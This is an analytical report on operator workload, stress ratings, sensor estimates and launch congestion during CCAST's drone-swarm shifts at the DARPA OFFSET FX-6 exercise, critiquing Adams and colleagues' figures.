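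The clearest problem was with the physical workload estimates. On 16 November, DARPA's distinguished visitors watched the first half hour of Commander 2's shift. When the shift began at 10:00, the commander rated their own stress at 6 out of 7 and physical workload at only 2, but the algorithm gave a physical score of 61 out of 100. Adams and colleagues are confident that the commander was not active enough to justify that score. They attribute the high physical scores to stress early in the shift and to stress combined with fatigue later.

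This could turn a normal reading into overload. At 10:43, the physical score was 63 and the total was 60.6, just above the overload threshold of 60. The physical score had been 18 at 10:12, and using that value at 10:43 would lower the total to about 52. The true physical workload at 10:43 may have been somewhat higher than 18, but even a score of 55 would have brought the total below 60.

Stress cannot be the whole explanation, however. The commander gave the same stress rating at 10:12 as at 10:00, but the physical score was less than a third as high. The next day at 12:20, Commander 2 rated both stress and fatigue at 2 out of 7, and the physical score was 62. Arm movements or a faulty reading might account for some of these jumps. The study's entry for 11:20 on 16 November also looks like a copying error. It repeats the cognitive, speech and physical scores from 10:20 to the second decimal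 place, and it is the only one of the 33 entries whose components do not add up to the printed total.

The cognitive network also uses heart rate, so stress could inflate its scores too. Adams and colleagues think the effect was small, and the figures for 16 November mostly support this. The cognitive score was 44 at 10:00, when the commander reported a stress level of 6, and 57 at 11:50, when the reported stress level had fallen to 4.

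## What the sensors found at FX-6

Across the twelve shifts with sensor data, the commanders' estimated workload averaged 46.58 on the scale of 0 to 100, well below the overload threshold of 60. Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates reached the threshold. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. No estimate counted as underload, though the substituted values made such an estimate almost impossible.

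CCAST completed twenty shifts at FX-6, and Adams and colleagues began collecting data once the team had moved from system integration to the mission. They collected no data from the 15 November shift because I3's hardware failed after a few minutes and Commander 1 had to take over. The loss matters because equipment failures coincided with some of the highest workload on other days. Without the four all-virtual sessions in the hotel, the average is 46.27.

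In the table, the last column divides each shift's overload estimates by its usable estimates.

| Shift | Commander | Average | Highest | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 13:00 (hotel) | 1 | 45.25 | 61.56 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 (hotel) | 1 | 51.88 | 67.19 | 72 | 9.5% |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 (hotel) | 2 | 47.66 | 58.55 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 Nov, 18:00 (hotel) | 1 | 44.22 | 54.08 | 0 | 0% |
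| 12 Nov, 08:30 | 2 | 48.68 | 64.61 | 35 | 3.3% |
| 13 Nov, 14:30 | 1 | 44.40 | 64.19 | 25 | 2.2% |
| 14 Nov, 08:00 | 1 | 43.07 | 63.61 | 12 | 0.5% |
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | 2 | 50.48 | 70.23 | 127 | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | 2 | 50.25 | 69.59 | 76 | 6.1% |
| 17 Nov, 14:00 | 1 | 41.73 | 54.63 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | 2 | 48.42 | 63.57 | 25 | 2.3% |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 | both, but only 1 wore sensors | 42.20 | 58.36 | 0 | 0% |

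Commander 2's workload estimates averaged 49.56, about five points higher than Commander 1's, and 4.8% of them were in overload, compared with 1.7% for Commander 1. But Commander 2 also had the two most eventful shifts, on 16 and 17 November, so the differences may have little to do with who was in command.

Oddly, the highest average came from a session in the hotel. At 15:00 on 11 November, Commander 1 directed 26 virtual vehicles from a conference room and spent six minutes of about an hour in overload. Adams and colleagues do not explain this result. The algorithm had no speech data and no real noise readings for that session, and Commander 1's own workload ratings were the lowest of any shift, so the estimates may have been too high.

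The study reports the last shift inconsistently. Its text gives the average as 43.02 instead of 42.20 and calls it Commander 1's lowest at the training site, although the previous afternoon's average was lower. Either figure is in the normal range.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues report that 3.2% of estimates were in overload, but the correct figure is 3.1%. They appear to have divided the 377 overload estimates by the 11,804 normal ones instead of by the total. Either figure is small, which is hard to reconcile with their statement in the abstract that workload crossed the threshold "frequently".

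Eight of the twelve shifts had at least one overload estimate, and on 16 November the estimates repeatedly moved back and forth across the threshold. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, from September 2024, Adams said that workload crossed the threshold frequently "but just for a few minutes at a time". "Frequently" fits the number of shifts affected, but not the amount of time spent in overload. Only the longest spells lasted a few minutes, and on four of the eight shifts all the overload estimates together came to about two minutes or less.

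The total of 31 minutes depends heavily on where the threshold lies. On 16 November, the estimates had an average of 50.48 and a standard deviation of 6.25. A bell curve with those values would put about 6% of estimates above the threshold of 60, close to the actual 7.7%. Adding five points to every estimate would raise that 6% to about 23%. The constant visual value could easily have made estimates too low by that much in busy periods, while stress could have made others too high. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing parts of a shift than for establishing how long a commander was overloaded.

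These figures come from the version of the study posted in July 2023. Adams and colleagues list it as accepted that April for a special issue of the journal *Field Robotics* on OFFSET, and as pages 837 to 881 of the journal's third volume. *DARPA Breakthrough*, a later unsigned news item, instead names *IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics*, and ZME Science also credits the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, as publisher. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) still cites *Field Robotics*. The two journals are easy to confuse because a call for papers from IEEE RAS (2026), the association's robotics society, uses the name *Field Robotics* but sends authors to the submission site of the *Transactions*. None of this later coverage contains a revised workload figure, and ZME Science quotes the same abstract and gives the same vehicle counts for the largest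 shift. There is therefore no sign that the results changed, although a table could have been corrected without changing the abstract.

### The visitors' day, 16 November

DARPA's guests, the largest group of visitors at any of the exercises, watched CCAST from 10:00 until about 10:35 on 16 November. The team wanted to send out every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving during the visit. Commander 2 was in charge of the 91 real vehicles in the launch area, 81 of which were drones.

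Commander 2 loaded the mission plan at 10:00 and launched it within seconds. The plan had eight tactics, each for several vehicles, and many of the vehicles soon blocked one another in the cramped launch area. Brown and Adams explain that the area had grown with each exercise, but so had the swarm, and the vehicles needed extra room because of errors in their GPS positions.

A commander would usually have waited for the blocked vehicles to free themselves. With the guests watching, Commander 2 started composing new orders early to clear the blockages and spread the swarm across the town. Workload spiked around 10:03, and the first overload estimates came within five minutes of launch.

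At 10:07 the workload estimate reached 70.23, the highest on any shift. Commander 2 was trying to work out which drones were still stuck above the launch area, and also needed to know whether returning drones had completed their tactics or been neutralised by simulated threats.

The threats had neutralised a large part of the first wave, and the number of active vehicles was falling steeply. At around 10:15, the mobile medic revived the drones that had landed, and the field crew changed their batteries. As they were finishing, Commander 2 prepared the next set of orders, and workload rose again between 10:17 and 10:19. The commander issued fourteen tactics between 10:19 and 10:20.

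For the next five minutes, Commander 2 tried to send out larger groups. This caused more blockages, and the threats again reduced the number of active vehicles. The longest period of overload during the visit lasted 2 minutes and 10 seconds, between 10:23 and 10:25. Just before 10:35, the commander issued one tactic intended for nearly sixty vehicles.

During the visit, 74 different real vehicles went out, many more than once. Of the 432 workload estimates from this period, 70 (16.2%) were in overload, and the average was 54.85. After the guests left, 57 of 1,216 estimates (4.7%) were in overload, and the average fell to 48.92. Work continued after the visit, with the team adding 30 virtual vehicles and Commander 2 deploying 103 different vehicles in the rest of the shift. The faster pace during the visit probably explains much of the difference, but the visit also coincided with the crowded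 launch and with Commander 2's highest stress ratings, so the visit's effect cannot be isolated.

The longest overload spell of the shift came after the guests had gone, when the estimates stayed between 60.36 and 64.53 for 3 minutes and 35 seconds between 10:43 and 10:46. Commander 2 was trying to find out how many vehicles were still active, how many were neutralised and how many drones needed new batteries. The spell may not have been true overload, because the physical score at 10:43 was implausibly high.

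That period accounts for about 43 of the 57 overload estimates after the visit. Another half-minute of overload came around 10:54, when Commander 2 had just launched the second phase of the mission plan and was composing orders for groups of seven drones. Between 11:19 and 11:22, the commander sent ground vehicles on various tasks, usually one to four at a time. Only four of the 48 estimates from those minutes were in the overload range. The remaining hour or so of the shift had hardly any overload estimates.

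### Wind and network failures, 17 November

Commander 2 was in charge again at noon the next day. The team had planned to use 118 real vehicles, but gusts reached 28 miles an hour, the strongest CCAST had faced during a shift, so the team decided to test two drones before risking the others. The radio network then failed repeatedly for much of the first hour and a half. Each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle, and it usually restarted I3 too.

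By about 12:30, the team thought it had fixed the problem. Commander 2 composed the order for the test flight at 12:37, but I3's game engine crashed. The commander issued the order a minute later, after a restart, and the two drones took off. I3 did not display the drones' tactic, and Commander 2 was in overload at 12:40 while fixing the display.

The longest overload period in the study began a few minutes later. It lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, between 12:44 and 12:48, with an average workload of 65.16 and a peak of 69.59. The network problems had returned, and the team was restarting the dispatcher and I3 with 30 virtual vehicles. Commander 2 composed orders and tried to issue them, but the system kept failing. Few vehicles, if any, were moving.

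This spell is more convincing than the one at 10:43 the day before. The cognitive score was in the overload range throughout, and the speech score often was too, which matches what the commander was doing. The spell also ended quickly, with the total back down to 44 at 12:50.

At 12:56 the team increased the number of virtual vehicles to 125. Commander 2 sent them across the town around 13:00, but they reported no tags, so the team shut everything down and restarted. The commander relaunched the mission plan at 13:08 and composed more orders between 13:10 and 13:18, by which time over 100 virtual vehicles had tasks. Workload rose but mostly remained in the normal range. Virtual vehicles could not block one another and carried out their tactics automatically, so Commander 2 had few of the usual breakdowns even with a large swarm.

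The team switched back to real vehicles at 13:30, using 81 alongside 30 virtual ones. Commander 2 launched the mission plan a minute later, but I3 was not receiving the vehicles' positions. Almost immediately, drones started falling. They were 3DR Solos, an older model. The team mainly suspected that the wind had tilted them further than their settings allowed, causing them to stop correcting their flight. It also considered a problem with the barometer settings or a hardware failure.

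Other team members were asking Commander 2 to bring the Solos back, but the commander could not issue the orders until I3 was receiving data again. Commander 2 restored the connection by changing a communication port and began recalling the drones at 13:37. The cognitive, speech and physical scores all rose during this period, although stress may explain the physical increase. At 13:40 the total was 54.9, which was high for the shift but below overload.

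For the rest of the shift, Commander 2 tried to move several ground vehicles from the launch area to a building, but they did not respond as expected. The commander had to check whether each one had received its tactic and was carrying it out, while discussing the problem with the team leader and taking instructions. This led to another brief overload between 13:46 and 13:47.

### What the peaks had in common

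On both days, overload clustered around composing orders, diagnosing faults and working out what had happened to vehicles. Estimated workload tended to rise before the log recorded an order, which makes sense if preparing an order takes most of the effort. Having many vehicles in motion was less of a problem, at least when they were virtual and did what Commander 2 had asked.

The afternoon of 18 November fits the same pattern, even though Commander 1's workload never reached overload. When the shift began at 14:00, Commander 2 was responsible for launching the mission plan, and Commander 1's total workload was 34. It was 52 at 14:10 and stayed elevated until 14:19 while the team tried to find out why some drones had not launched. It was 52 again at 14:50 because Commander 1 was selecting virtual vehicles one by one to avoid sending out real ones. Commander 1's cognitive score was between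 10 and 13 out of 100 during the quiet moments at 14:00, 14:20, 14:30 and 14:40, but above 50 at 14:10 and 14:50.

Composing orders did not always cause overload. Commander 2 issued many orders between 13:10 and 13:18 on 17 November with only a modest rise in workload, possibly because the system was working by then and nobody was pressing for immediate results. During the high peaks, Commander 2 was usually hurrying, unsure what the vehicles were doing, or both. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of episodes, and Adams and colleagues did not test it statistically.

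The researchers worked out the causes of the peaks afterwards by comparing the estimates with notes, video and system logs. The timing can easily be off by a minute or more, because body signals lag behind activity. They published detailed accounts of the peaks for only three shifts. They link the 25 overload estimates from a fourth shift, on 13 November, to a test of sprinters' technology during which Commander 1 could not rely on the dispatcher to choose vehicles. The other 149 overload estimates, 40% of the total, come from five shifts whose peaks they do not explain. Nearly half of those are from the puzzling hour in the hotel.

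### A short peak in a long shift

A few minutes of overload barely affect a shift's average. Without the 12:44 spell on 17 November, the longest of all, that shift's average would fall only from 50.3 to 49.6. Averages also include periods of waiting, such as those on the afternoon of 18 November. A commander who works steadily for two hours can have the same average as one who has little to do for most of that time and far too much for five minutes, though the second is more likely to miss something important.

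The timing of those five minutes matters even more, because workload at FX-6 often peaked when something had gone wrong, which is when the swarm was most likely to need the commander's help. Four minutes is also a good part of a drone's flying time on one battery. If the 12:44 spell had started at 13:31 instead, Commander 2 would have been in overload while drones were falling and colleagues were asking for the rest to come back. But almost nothing was moving during that spell, the longest overload in the study, so the lack of apparent harm is weak evidence that a commander could safely be overloaded for that long with a full swarm in the air.

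## What the commanders said

About every ten minutes during a shift, Adams asked the commander for seven ratings, five on the components of workload and two on stress and fatigue. The commander answered aloud on a scale from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). Adams and colleagues had explained the terms beforehand, so Adams soon asked for each rating with only the commander's name and a single word, such as "cognitive". No sensor measured visual workload, so these in situ ratings are the only evidence about it from FX-6.

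### From ratings to a score

The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 1 to 100 so they could compare them with the sensor estimates. A rating of 2 became 18, a 3 became 34, a 4 became 50.5 and a 5 became 67. After the exercise, each commander divided 100 points among the five workload components according to how much each had affected their overall workload.

| Component | Commander 1's weights | Commander 2's weights |
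|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 25% | 40% |
| Visual | 35% | 20% |
| Speech | 20% | 15% |
| Auditory | 15% | 10% |
| Physical | 5% | 15% |

At 10:00 on 16 November, for example, Commander 2 rated physical workload 2 and the other four components 3. In the overall score, each 3 counted as 34 and the 2 counted as 18. The four components rated 3 have a combined weight of 85%, so the overall score was 0.85 × 34 + 0.15 × 18, or 31.6.

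The choice of weights makes a modest difference. Commander 2 (11:55 on 16 November) and Commander 1 (15:25 on 18 November) gave the same five ratings, but their weighted scores were 53.0 and 48.9, respectively.

### Workload, stress and fatigue

Rated workload averaged 33 across the twelve shifts, compared with 46.6 for the sensor estimates.

| Shift | Commander | Rated workload | Sensor estimate | Stress | Fatigue |
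|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 13:00 (hotel) | 1 | 28.1 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 34.0 |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 (hotel) | 1 | 22.1 | 51.9 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 (hotel) | 2 | 28.1 | 47.7 | 14.6 | 24.4 |
| 11 Nov, 18:00 (hotel) | 1 | 31.9 | 44.2 | 31.1 | 50.5 |
| 12 Nov, 08:30 | 2 | 36.6 | 48.7 | 26.9 | 51.9 |
| 13 Nov, 14:30 | 1 | 35.2 | 44.4 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| 14 Nov, 08:00 | 1 | 37.2 | 43.1 | 32.4 | 52.3 |
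| 16 Nov, 10:00 | 2 | 43.9 | 50.5 | 63.5 | 44.7 |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | 2 | 32.7 | 50.3 | 26.7 | 43.1 |
| 17 Nov, 14:00 | 1 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 22.4 | 31.7 |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | 2 | 28.7 | 48.4 | 18.0 | 39.0 |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 | 1 (command shared) | 37.5 | 42.2 | 41.7 | 35.4 |

Rated workload was highest on 16 November, when DARPA's visitors were watching, but Commander 2's cognitive ratings that day averaged about 4, the middle of the scale. The study reports individual ratings for three shifts, including the one on 16 November, and none of the 165 workload ratings from those shifts is a 6 or a 7.

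Commander 2 rated stress at 7 about fifteen minutes before the visitors' shift and at 6 for the first twenty minutes, after which it settled at around 4. Two days later, the same commander rated it 2 every time. Commander 1's most stressful shift was the first measured session in the hotel, even though every vehicle was virtual and no mistake could have hurt anyone.

Fatigue built up during shifts. On both 16 and 17 November, Commander 2's rating rose from 2 at the start to 5 about two hours later. Average ratings were highest in the long morning shifts on 12 and 14 November and in the last of the day's five sessions in the hotel. Commander 2 said afterwards that shifts longer than three hours consistently brought physical fatigue near the end, but thought sitting down would have relieved it.

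### Where ratings and sensors disagreed

For three shifts, Adams and colleagues paired each rating with the average of the twelve sensor estimates from the same minute. The correlations below are recalculated from those figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings and estimates rose and fell together perfectly, and a negative correlation means they tended to move in opposite directions.

| Shift | Ratings below the estimate | Average rating | Average estimate | Correlation |
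|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | 8 of 13 | 45 | 51 | −0.6 |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | 10 of 10 | 34 | 49 | 0.5 |
| 18 Nov, 13:30 | 5 of 10 | 41 | 42 | 0.1 |

At 10:43 on 16 November, the workload estimate was 60.6, just inside the overload range, while Commander 2's rating was 39, the second lowest of the shift. The implausibly high physical score at that moment accounts for only part of the gap.

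The commanders may have understated how hard they were working. Both had spent four years on the system and had reason to want it to succeed, and one of the project's leaders was asking the questions. Commander 2 rated stress at 6 and 7, so was not reluctant to give high ratings in general, but it is probably easier to admit to nerves in front of visitors than to admit that the job is too much for one person.

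Stress could also have pushed the sensor estimates up. At 10:00 on 16 November, when Commander 2 was under high stress and about to launch the mission plan, the estimate was 22 points above the rating. The gap averaged about 12 points over the four ratings taken during the visit, and between 2 and 3 points afterwards. But on 17 November it averaged nearly 16 points even though Commander 2 never rated stress above 3, so stress cannot explain most of that day's gap.

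A simpler explanation for much of the gap between the ratings and the sensor estimates is that nobody calibrated the two scales to each other. At 12:34 on 17 November, Commander 2 rated every component at 2, for an overall score of 18. The constant that stood in for visual workload adds 19.5 points to every sensor estimate on that shift, so the estimate could not have been as low as 18. The totals also combine the components differently. Ten extra points of physical workload add two points to the sensor total but only half a point to Commander 1's rated total. So the gap between the average rating of 33 and the average sensor estimate of 46.6 does not show that the commanders underestimated their workload, and the overload threshold of 60 has no established meaning for the ratings.

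On 16 November, though, the ratings and estimates moved in opposite directions, which different scales would not explain. Part of the problem was that the ratings hardly varied. Commander 2 rated cognitive workload 4 at eleven of the thirteen moments, while the sensor-based cognitive score at those moments ranged from 38 to 58. The only 5 came at 11:55, when the score was 39. Adams and colleagues write that the cognitive estimates "loosely track" the ratings and name the seven-point scale as a limitation. The figures are better evidence that the scale was a limitation than that the estimates tracked the ratings.

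The workload ratings may also partly reflect fatigue and stress. On 16 and 17 November, Commander 2's workload ratings tended to rise with fatigue (correlations of about 0.6 and 0.7), so the same work may have felt harder as the shift went on. On 18 November, Commander 1's ratings tended to rise with stress instead (correlation of about 0.85). At 14:20 and 14:30, Commander 1 had almost nothing to do but reported moderate stress and rated overall workload at 44 and 46, well above the sensor estimates of 36 and 35. These patterns are only suggestive because each shift had just ten to thirteen ratings.

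### Why measures of workload diverge

This kind of disagreement is common. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, had 150 people watch for threats and changes in a simulation of ground-robot operation. They recorded brain activity, heart signals, blood flow and eye movements, and asked for ratings. Several measures responded to task difficulty, but the researchers found no general workload factor behind them all. They advised particular caution in applying several measures to an individual operator, and FX-6 had only two operators.

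Better instruments might narrow the differences, but Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, doubt that they would remove them. A person's sense of effort, bodily response and division of attention are different things and need not change together. They also point out that people differ in their ratings and body signals, so one person may rate even a trivial task higher than another person does. They suggest measuring change from each person's baseline. Adams and colleagues describe no such correction for the ratings or the heart signals.

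*Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* (Dias, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports on 72 US Air Force clinicians who wore chest-strap sensors while treating simulated casualties in a mock aircraft. Their median heart rate rose from 81 beats a minute at rest to 104 during the simulation, so the sensors easily distinguished work from rest. But the raw heart measures were almost unrelated to how demanding the clinicians said the work was. After the researchers accounted for each person's resting level, one measure of the variation between successive heartbeats tracked the ratings, but heart rate still did not.

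Ratings can also be more sensitive than physiological measures. *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* (Odoh, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 35 people guided a ring along a wire with a remote robot arm while doing a memory task at four levels of difficulty. Their spoken ratings of cognitive workload rose with each level, but pulse rate, pulse variability and skin response did not distinguish the levels. Each trial lasted only a minute, which may have been too short for the body signals to respond fully.

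The measures do sometimes agree. *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996) found that ratings given during a tracking task correlated with heart-rate variability, performance and ratings given afterwards. Quick spoken ratings therefore have some value, and sensor estimates are not automatically more trustworthy. The FX-6 sensor estimates relied on substituted values and on networks trained for another job, so they cannot show whether the commanders rated themselves correctly.

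A rating can also depend on what came just before it. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones, tried to spot which colour of drone had disappeared, and rated their workload from 1 to 7. They tended to rate a given number of drones as more work when the previous clip had shown slightly more drones, and less when it had shown slightly fewer. The effect disappeared when the number of drones changed by a lot between clips. If something similar happens over minutes rather than seconds, a commander's rating during a lull could still reflect the busy period before it, though watching short clips is very different from commanding a swarm.

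### The moments without a rating

Ratings ten minutes apart can easily miss a peak that lasts two or three minutes. The three shifts with individual ratings had about 17 minutes of estimated overload, but only one of the 33 rated minutes had an average above the threshold.

On 17 November, only one scheduled rating would have coincided with high estimated workload. It was due at 12:40 but was missed because of a distraction. The longest overload spell of the study began at 12:44 and had ended by the next rating at 12:50, when Commander 2's rated workload was only 30. There was also no rating between 13:30 and 13:40, while drones were falling.

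One missed rating does not establish a pattern, but the busier a commander is, the harder it is to stop and answer seven questions. So the average of 33 probably describes the ordinary stretches of a shift better than the busiest ones.

### What the commanders remembered

After FX-6, Adams and colleagues asked both commanders whether overload had ever kept them from sustaining their effort or performance. Commander 1 reported feeling "red lined" when having to issue new orders constantly without being able to trust the dispatcher to choose the vehicles. On one early shift that mixed real and virtual vehicles, Commander 1 had to select only the virtual drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew outside.

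Commander 1 could not rely on the dispatcher on 13 November either, and felt close to the limit. Yet rated workload averaged 35 that day, and only 2.2% of the sensor estimates were in overload.

In Commander 1's second example of severe overload, position reports had fallen at least half a minute behind, but the team kept issuing orders. The commander called this "flying blind".

Commander 2 did not recall ever being overloaded enough for performance to suffer. Adams said in an interview for Oregon State University that the commanders answered no when she asked whether they had ever felt unable to continue. This is consistent with Commander 1's account, since people can feel red lined and keep going, but it omits how close to the limit Commander 1 had felt.

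One commander called choosing vehicles individually tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for anything at a higher level. Precise positioning was also hard. To place a waypoint within about two feet of a target, Commander 1 had to allow for errors in the reported positions of the target and the vehicle, and guess how the route planner would behave. The planner might discard waypoints that were too close together, or send a ground vehicle all the way around the town. Commander 2 had similar trouble nudging rovers into the exact spot needed to neutralise a target.

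Conversation also added to the commanders' workload. One commander singled out a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new orders. The other thought talking to people usually took little effort, apart from turning away from I3 to understand a request and then getting back into the display.

Mission plans involved little work but a lot of worry. Commander 1 said that anxiety was very high at launch, when one wrong signal could have serious consequences, even though the commander was not doing much. Adams likewise said in the interview that releasing a plan caused no real change in workload. A low workload score at launch may therefore be accurate without reflecting the commander's anxiety.

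The commanders also compared their shifts before and after the visitors' day. Commander 1 felt most of the pressure was gone and that new tools in I3 had made the job easier. Commander 2 reported less stress but doubted that workload had fallen much, because the team was still adding vehicles and capabilities. Yet Commander 2's average workload ratings had dropped from 44 on 16 November to 33 and 29 on the next two shifts, while the sensor averages had barely changed, from 50.5 to 50.3 and 48.4. Commander 2's later recollection agrees better with the sensor averages than with the ratings given at the time.

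## What the logs show about awareness and mission success

A commander can find a shift manageable and still be wrong about where many of the drones are. Adams and colleagues measured workload at FX-6 but did not test situation awareness, so their study cannot show how often this happened. They also published no mission score, such as the share of buildings surveyed or the number of hostiles found. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from logs of orders and vehicle activity, the experimenter's notes and the commanders' accounts.

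### How researchers test awareness

Mica Endsley presented the best-known test, the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), in 1988, and work on swarm displays still cites it, including *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025). The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks factual questions about what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record. A swarm commander might have to say how many drones are flying west of the church, which of the drones on the ground are neutralised, and which vehicles will need a new battery within five minutes.

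An easier method, the situation awareness rating technique (SART), asks people to rate their own awareness, but a commander who has not noticed a stranded drone has no reason to give a lower rating. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) used both methods in a framework for swarm experiments and found that people's tested awareness influenced both how aware they felt and how well they did the task. If the same holds for CCAST's commanders, their awareness affects how well the swarm performs, and measuring workload alone misses it.

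Adams and colleagues could not have frozen a live shift at FX-6, because drones in the air would have kept draining their batteries and a commander with a blank headset could not have recalled one that was heading for the safety crew. They also lacked a reliable record to check answers against, since GPS positions could be off by up to five metres and vehicles behind buildings dropped out of contact. But they could have frozen the sessions in the hotel, where every vehicle was virtual, or added one factual question to the ratings they collected every ten minutes.

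### What the logs counted

CCAST's software logged the tactics issued and the vehicles tasked, active and blocked. Adams and colleagues used these counts to show the commander's situation at each point in a shift. They also reported how many vehicles were available and how many different ones the commander deployed.

| Count | What it includes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Every real vehicle in the launch area and every virtual one | Some never leave |
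| Tasked | Vehicles to which the dispatcher has given a tactic | A real vehicle may fail to act on it |
| Active | Real vehicles carrying out a tactic | It leaves out virtual vehicles and can miss real ones that are out of contact |
| Blocked | Real vehicles that cannot find a clear route | Most are free again within half a minute |
| Deployed | Different vehicles sent out at some point in a shift | They may never have been out at the same time |

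The number of vehicles available can be much higher than the number deployed. On the afternoon of 18 November, CCAST had its largest swarm, with 140 real and 50 virtual vehicles available. The two commanders together deployed 110 of the 190. Virtual vehicles also raise the number tasked without adding the hardware failures that come with real ones.

A drop in the tasked count is ambiguous too. A vehicle leaves the count as soon as a simulated threat neutralises it, but also when it finishes its work, and a reader cannot tell from the log alone which happened.

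Logging often failed when the swarm was in trouble. When drones fell from the sky on 17 November, the log appeared to show no launches until about five minutes after the actual launch, because vehicle data wasn't getting through. On the afternoon of 18 November, the log omitted the mission plan's tactics and did not record the active vehicles accurately. Its count of tasked vehicles rose with each new order and never fell. It also did not record which of the two commanders had issued a tactic.

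Better logging would not have fully solved the problem. I3 and the logs both depended on reports that vehicles sent over the radio network. When a drone lost contact, the commander's display and the researchers' record both became inaccurate, so comparing them could not have revealed the commander's mistake.

### Traffic jams in the launch area

The most detailed analysis of the logs is Brown and Adams's congestion study, which covers a single FX-6 shift, the visitors' day on 16 November, when the network had no outages. They ruled out other shifts because of high winds, too few vehicles, or sprinters' tests that had grounded the main drones. The logs from the joint shifts with Northrop Grumman's team mixed the two swarms' vehicles, which were hard to separate.

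Brown and Adams had first asked, before the exercise, whether the planned swarm of 240 vehicles would fit in the launch area. DARPA had kept the area small so that teams would have to work out how to deploy a large swarm from it. CCAST's safety rules required at least 2 metres between two drones, 4 metres between a drone and a ground vehicle, and 6 metres between two ground vehicles.

| Site | Planned launch area | Vehicles that fit | Short of 240 by |
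|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Base Lewis-McChord (first choice for FX-6) | Road, 7.5 × 170 m | 112 drones, 18 ground | 110 |
| Fort Campbell | Mostly parking lot, 37 × 41 m | 192 drones, 14 ground | 34 |

Even these figures were optimistic, because earlier exercises had shown that vehicles often needed twice the minimum spacing to avoid jams. At Fort Campbell, the team got about the same total area, but it was split into three strips, and power lines ran along the road.

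Brown and Adams then simulated 60 drones surveying twelve buildings. They varied the spacing from 2 to 5 metres and sent the drones out all at once or in two, three, four or six waves, 90 seconds apart. They tried two sets of buildings at Lewis-McChord and compared a square grid with a hexagonal one at Fort Campbell. They ran each combination 20 times, or 800 runs per site. A script released the waves, so no commander was involved.

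Most blockages occurred in or near the launch area, especially when drones took off. At Fort Campbell, blockages rose again 14 to 19 minutes into the mission, when drones returned with low batteries or after finishing their tasks. Spacing the drones 4 or 5 metres apart reduced the total time they spent blocked. Splitting the launch into two or three waves usually helped, but more waves sometimes made blockages worse. The hexagonal grid saved space but caused more congestion.

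The number of blockages was a poor measure of congestion, because it can be low both when a swarm is moving freely and when it is barely moving. At Fort Campbell, the tightest spacing produced the fewest blockages but some of the longest total delays. A drone in a bad jam gets stuck once and stays stuck, whereas a drone in a mild jam may get stuck several times for a few seconds each time.

After FX-6, Brown and Adams ran the 16 November mission plan 20 times in the simulator and compared the results with the first hour of the real shift. They left out the ground vehicles, the simulated threats and all the orders Commander 2 had added to the plan.

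| Drone blockages | Real shift | Simulation average |
|---|---|---|
| New blockages at launch | 31 | 38 |
| Lasting up to 30 seconds | 195 | 203 |
| Lasting 30 to 60 seconds | 46 | 17 |

Very few blockages, real or simulated, lasted more than a minute. The timing also matched well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the real and simulated numbers of new blockages. Brown and Adams report a higher correlation of 0.996 for durations, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both sets consist mostly of very short blockages, and almost any two such sets would correlate strongly.

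Similar jams formed with no commander at all, so the main cause was the number of drones leaving a small space at once. A more capable commander, or a second one, could have staggered the launch, but the size of the parking lot would still have limited how quickly CCAST could get its swarm into the air.

Simulated drones usually freed themselves from blockages within 30 seconds without help, so it is unclear how much Commander 2 gained by stepping in early. In the real shift, Commander 2 issued many orders between 5 and 15 minutes after launch, some to clear blockages and others to give vehicles new tasks. Few new blockages were forming by then, mainly because many drones had been neutralised or had returned home. Some of the orders may have been unnecessary, though real drones also had faults that the simulated ones did not.

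Fewer blockages did not always mean the mission was going better. In the simulation, many drones blocked one another around a building in one corner of the site. The real shift had no congestion there because the building was heavily defended and the threats neutralised drones that came near it.

### Gaps in the commanders' picture

The clearest sign of poor awareness is that, during the overload periods at 10:07 and 10:43 in that same shift, Commander 2 was trying to find out, among other things, whether vehicles had been neutralised. I3 changed a vehicle's symbol when it was neutralised, so the information should have been available. Perhaps the symbols were hard to check across dozens of drones, or the updates arrived late.

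Poor awareness may have contributed to the high workload, since the commander had to work out what the swarm was doing before giving useful orders. If so, a display that clearly showed each vehicle's status might have reduced workload more than a smaller swarm would have.

When Commander 1 was "flying blind", the team knew that the position data was out of date and could allow for it. A delay in position reports that nobody notices is more dangerous, and the study did not measure how often that happened.

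Live video would have let the commander check some of what I3 displayed, but the team had found video of little use outdoors, and vehicles inside buildings were out of contact. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to a commander's workload. The commander would have to choose a feed, work out where its camera was pointing and look away from the rest of the swarm.

Sharing command also created uncertainty. On the afternoon of 18 November, neither commander could see a tactic the other was preparing until it had been sent to the vehicles. Commander 2 said afterwards that it took effort to work out which commander's orders had caused something near the boundary between their areas.

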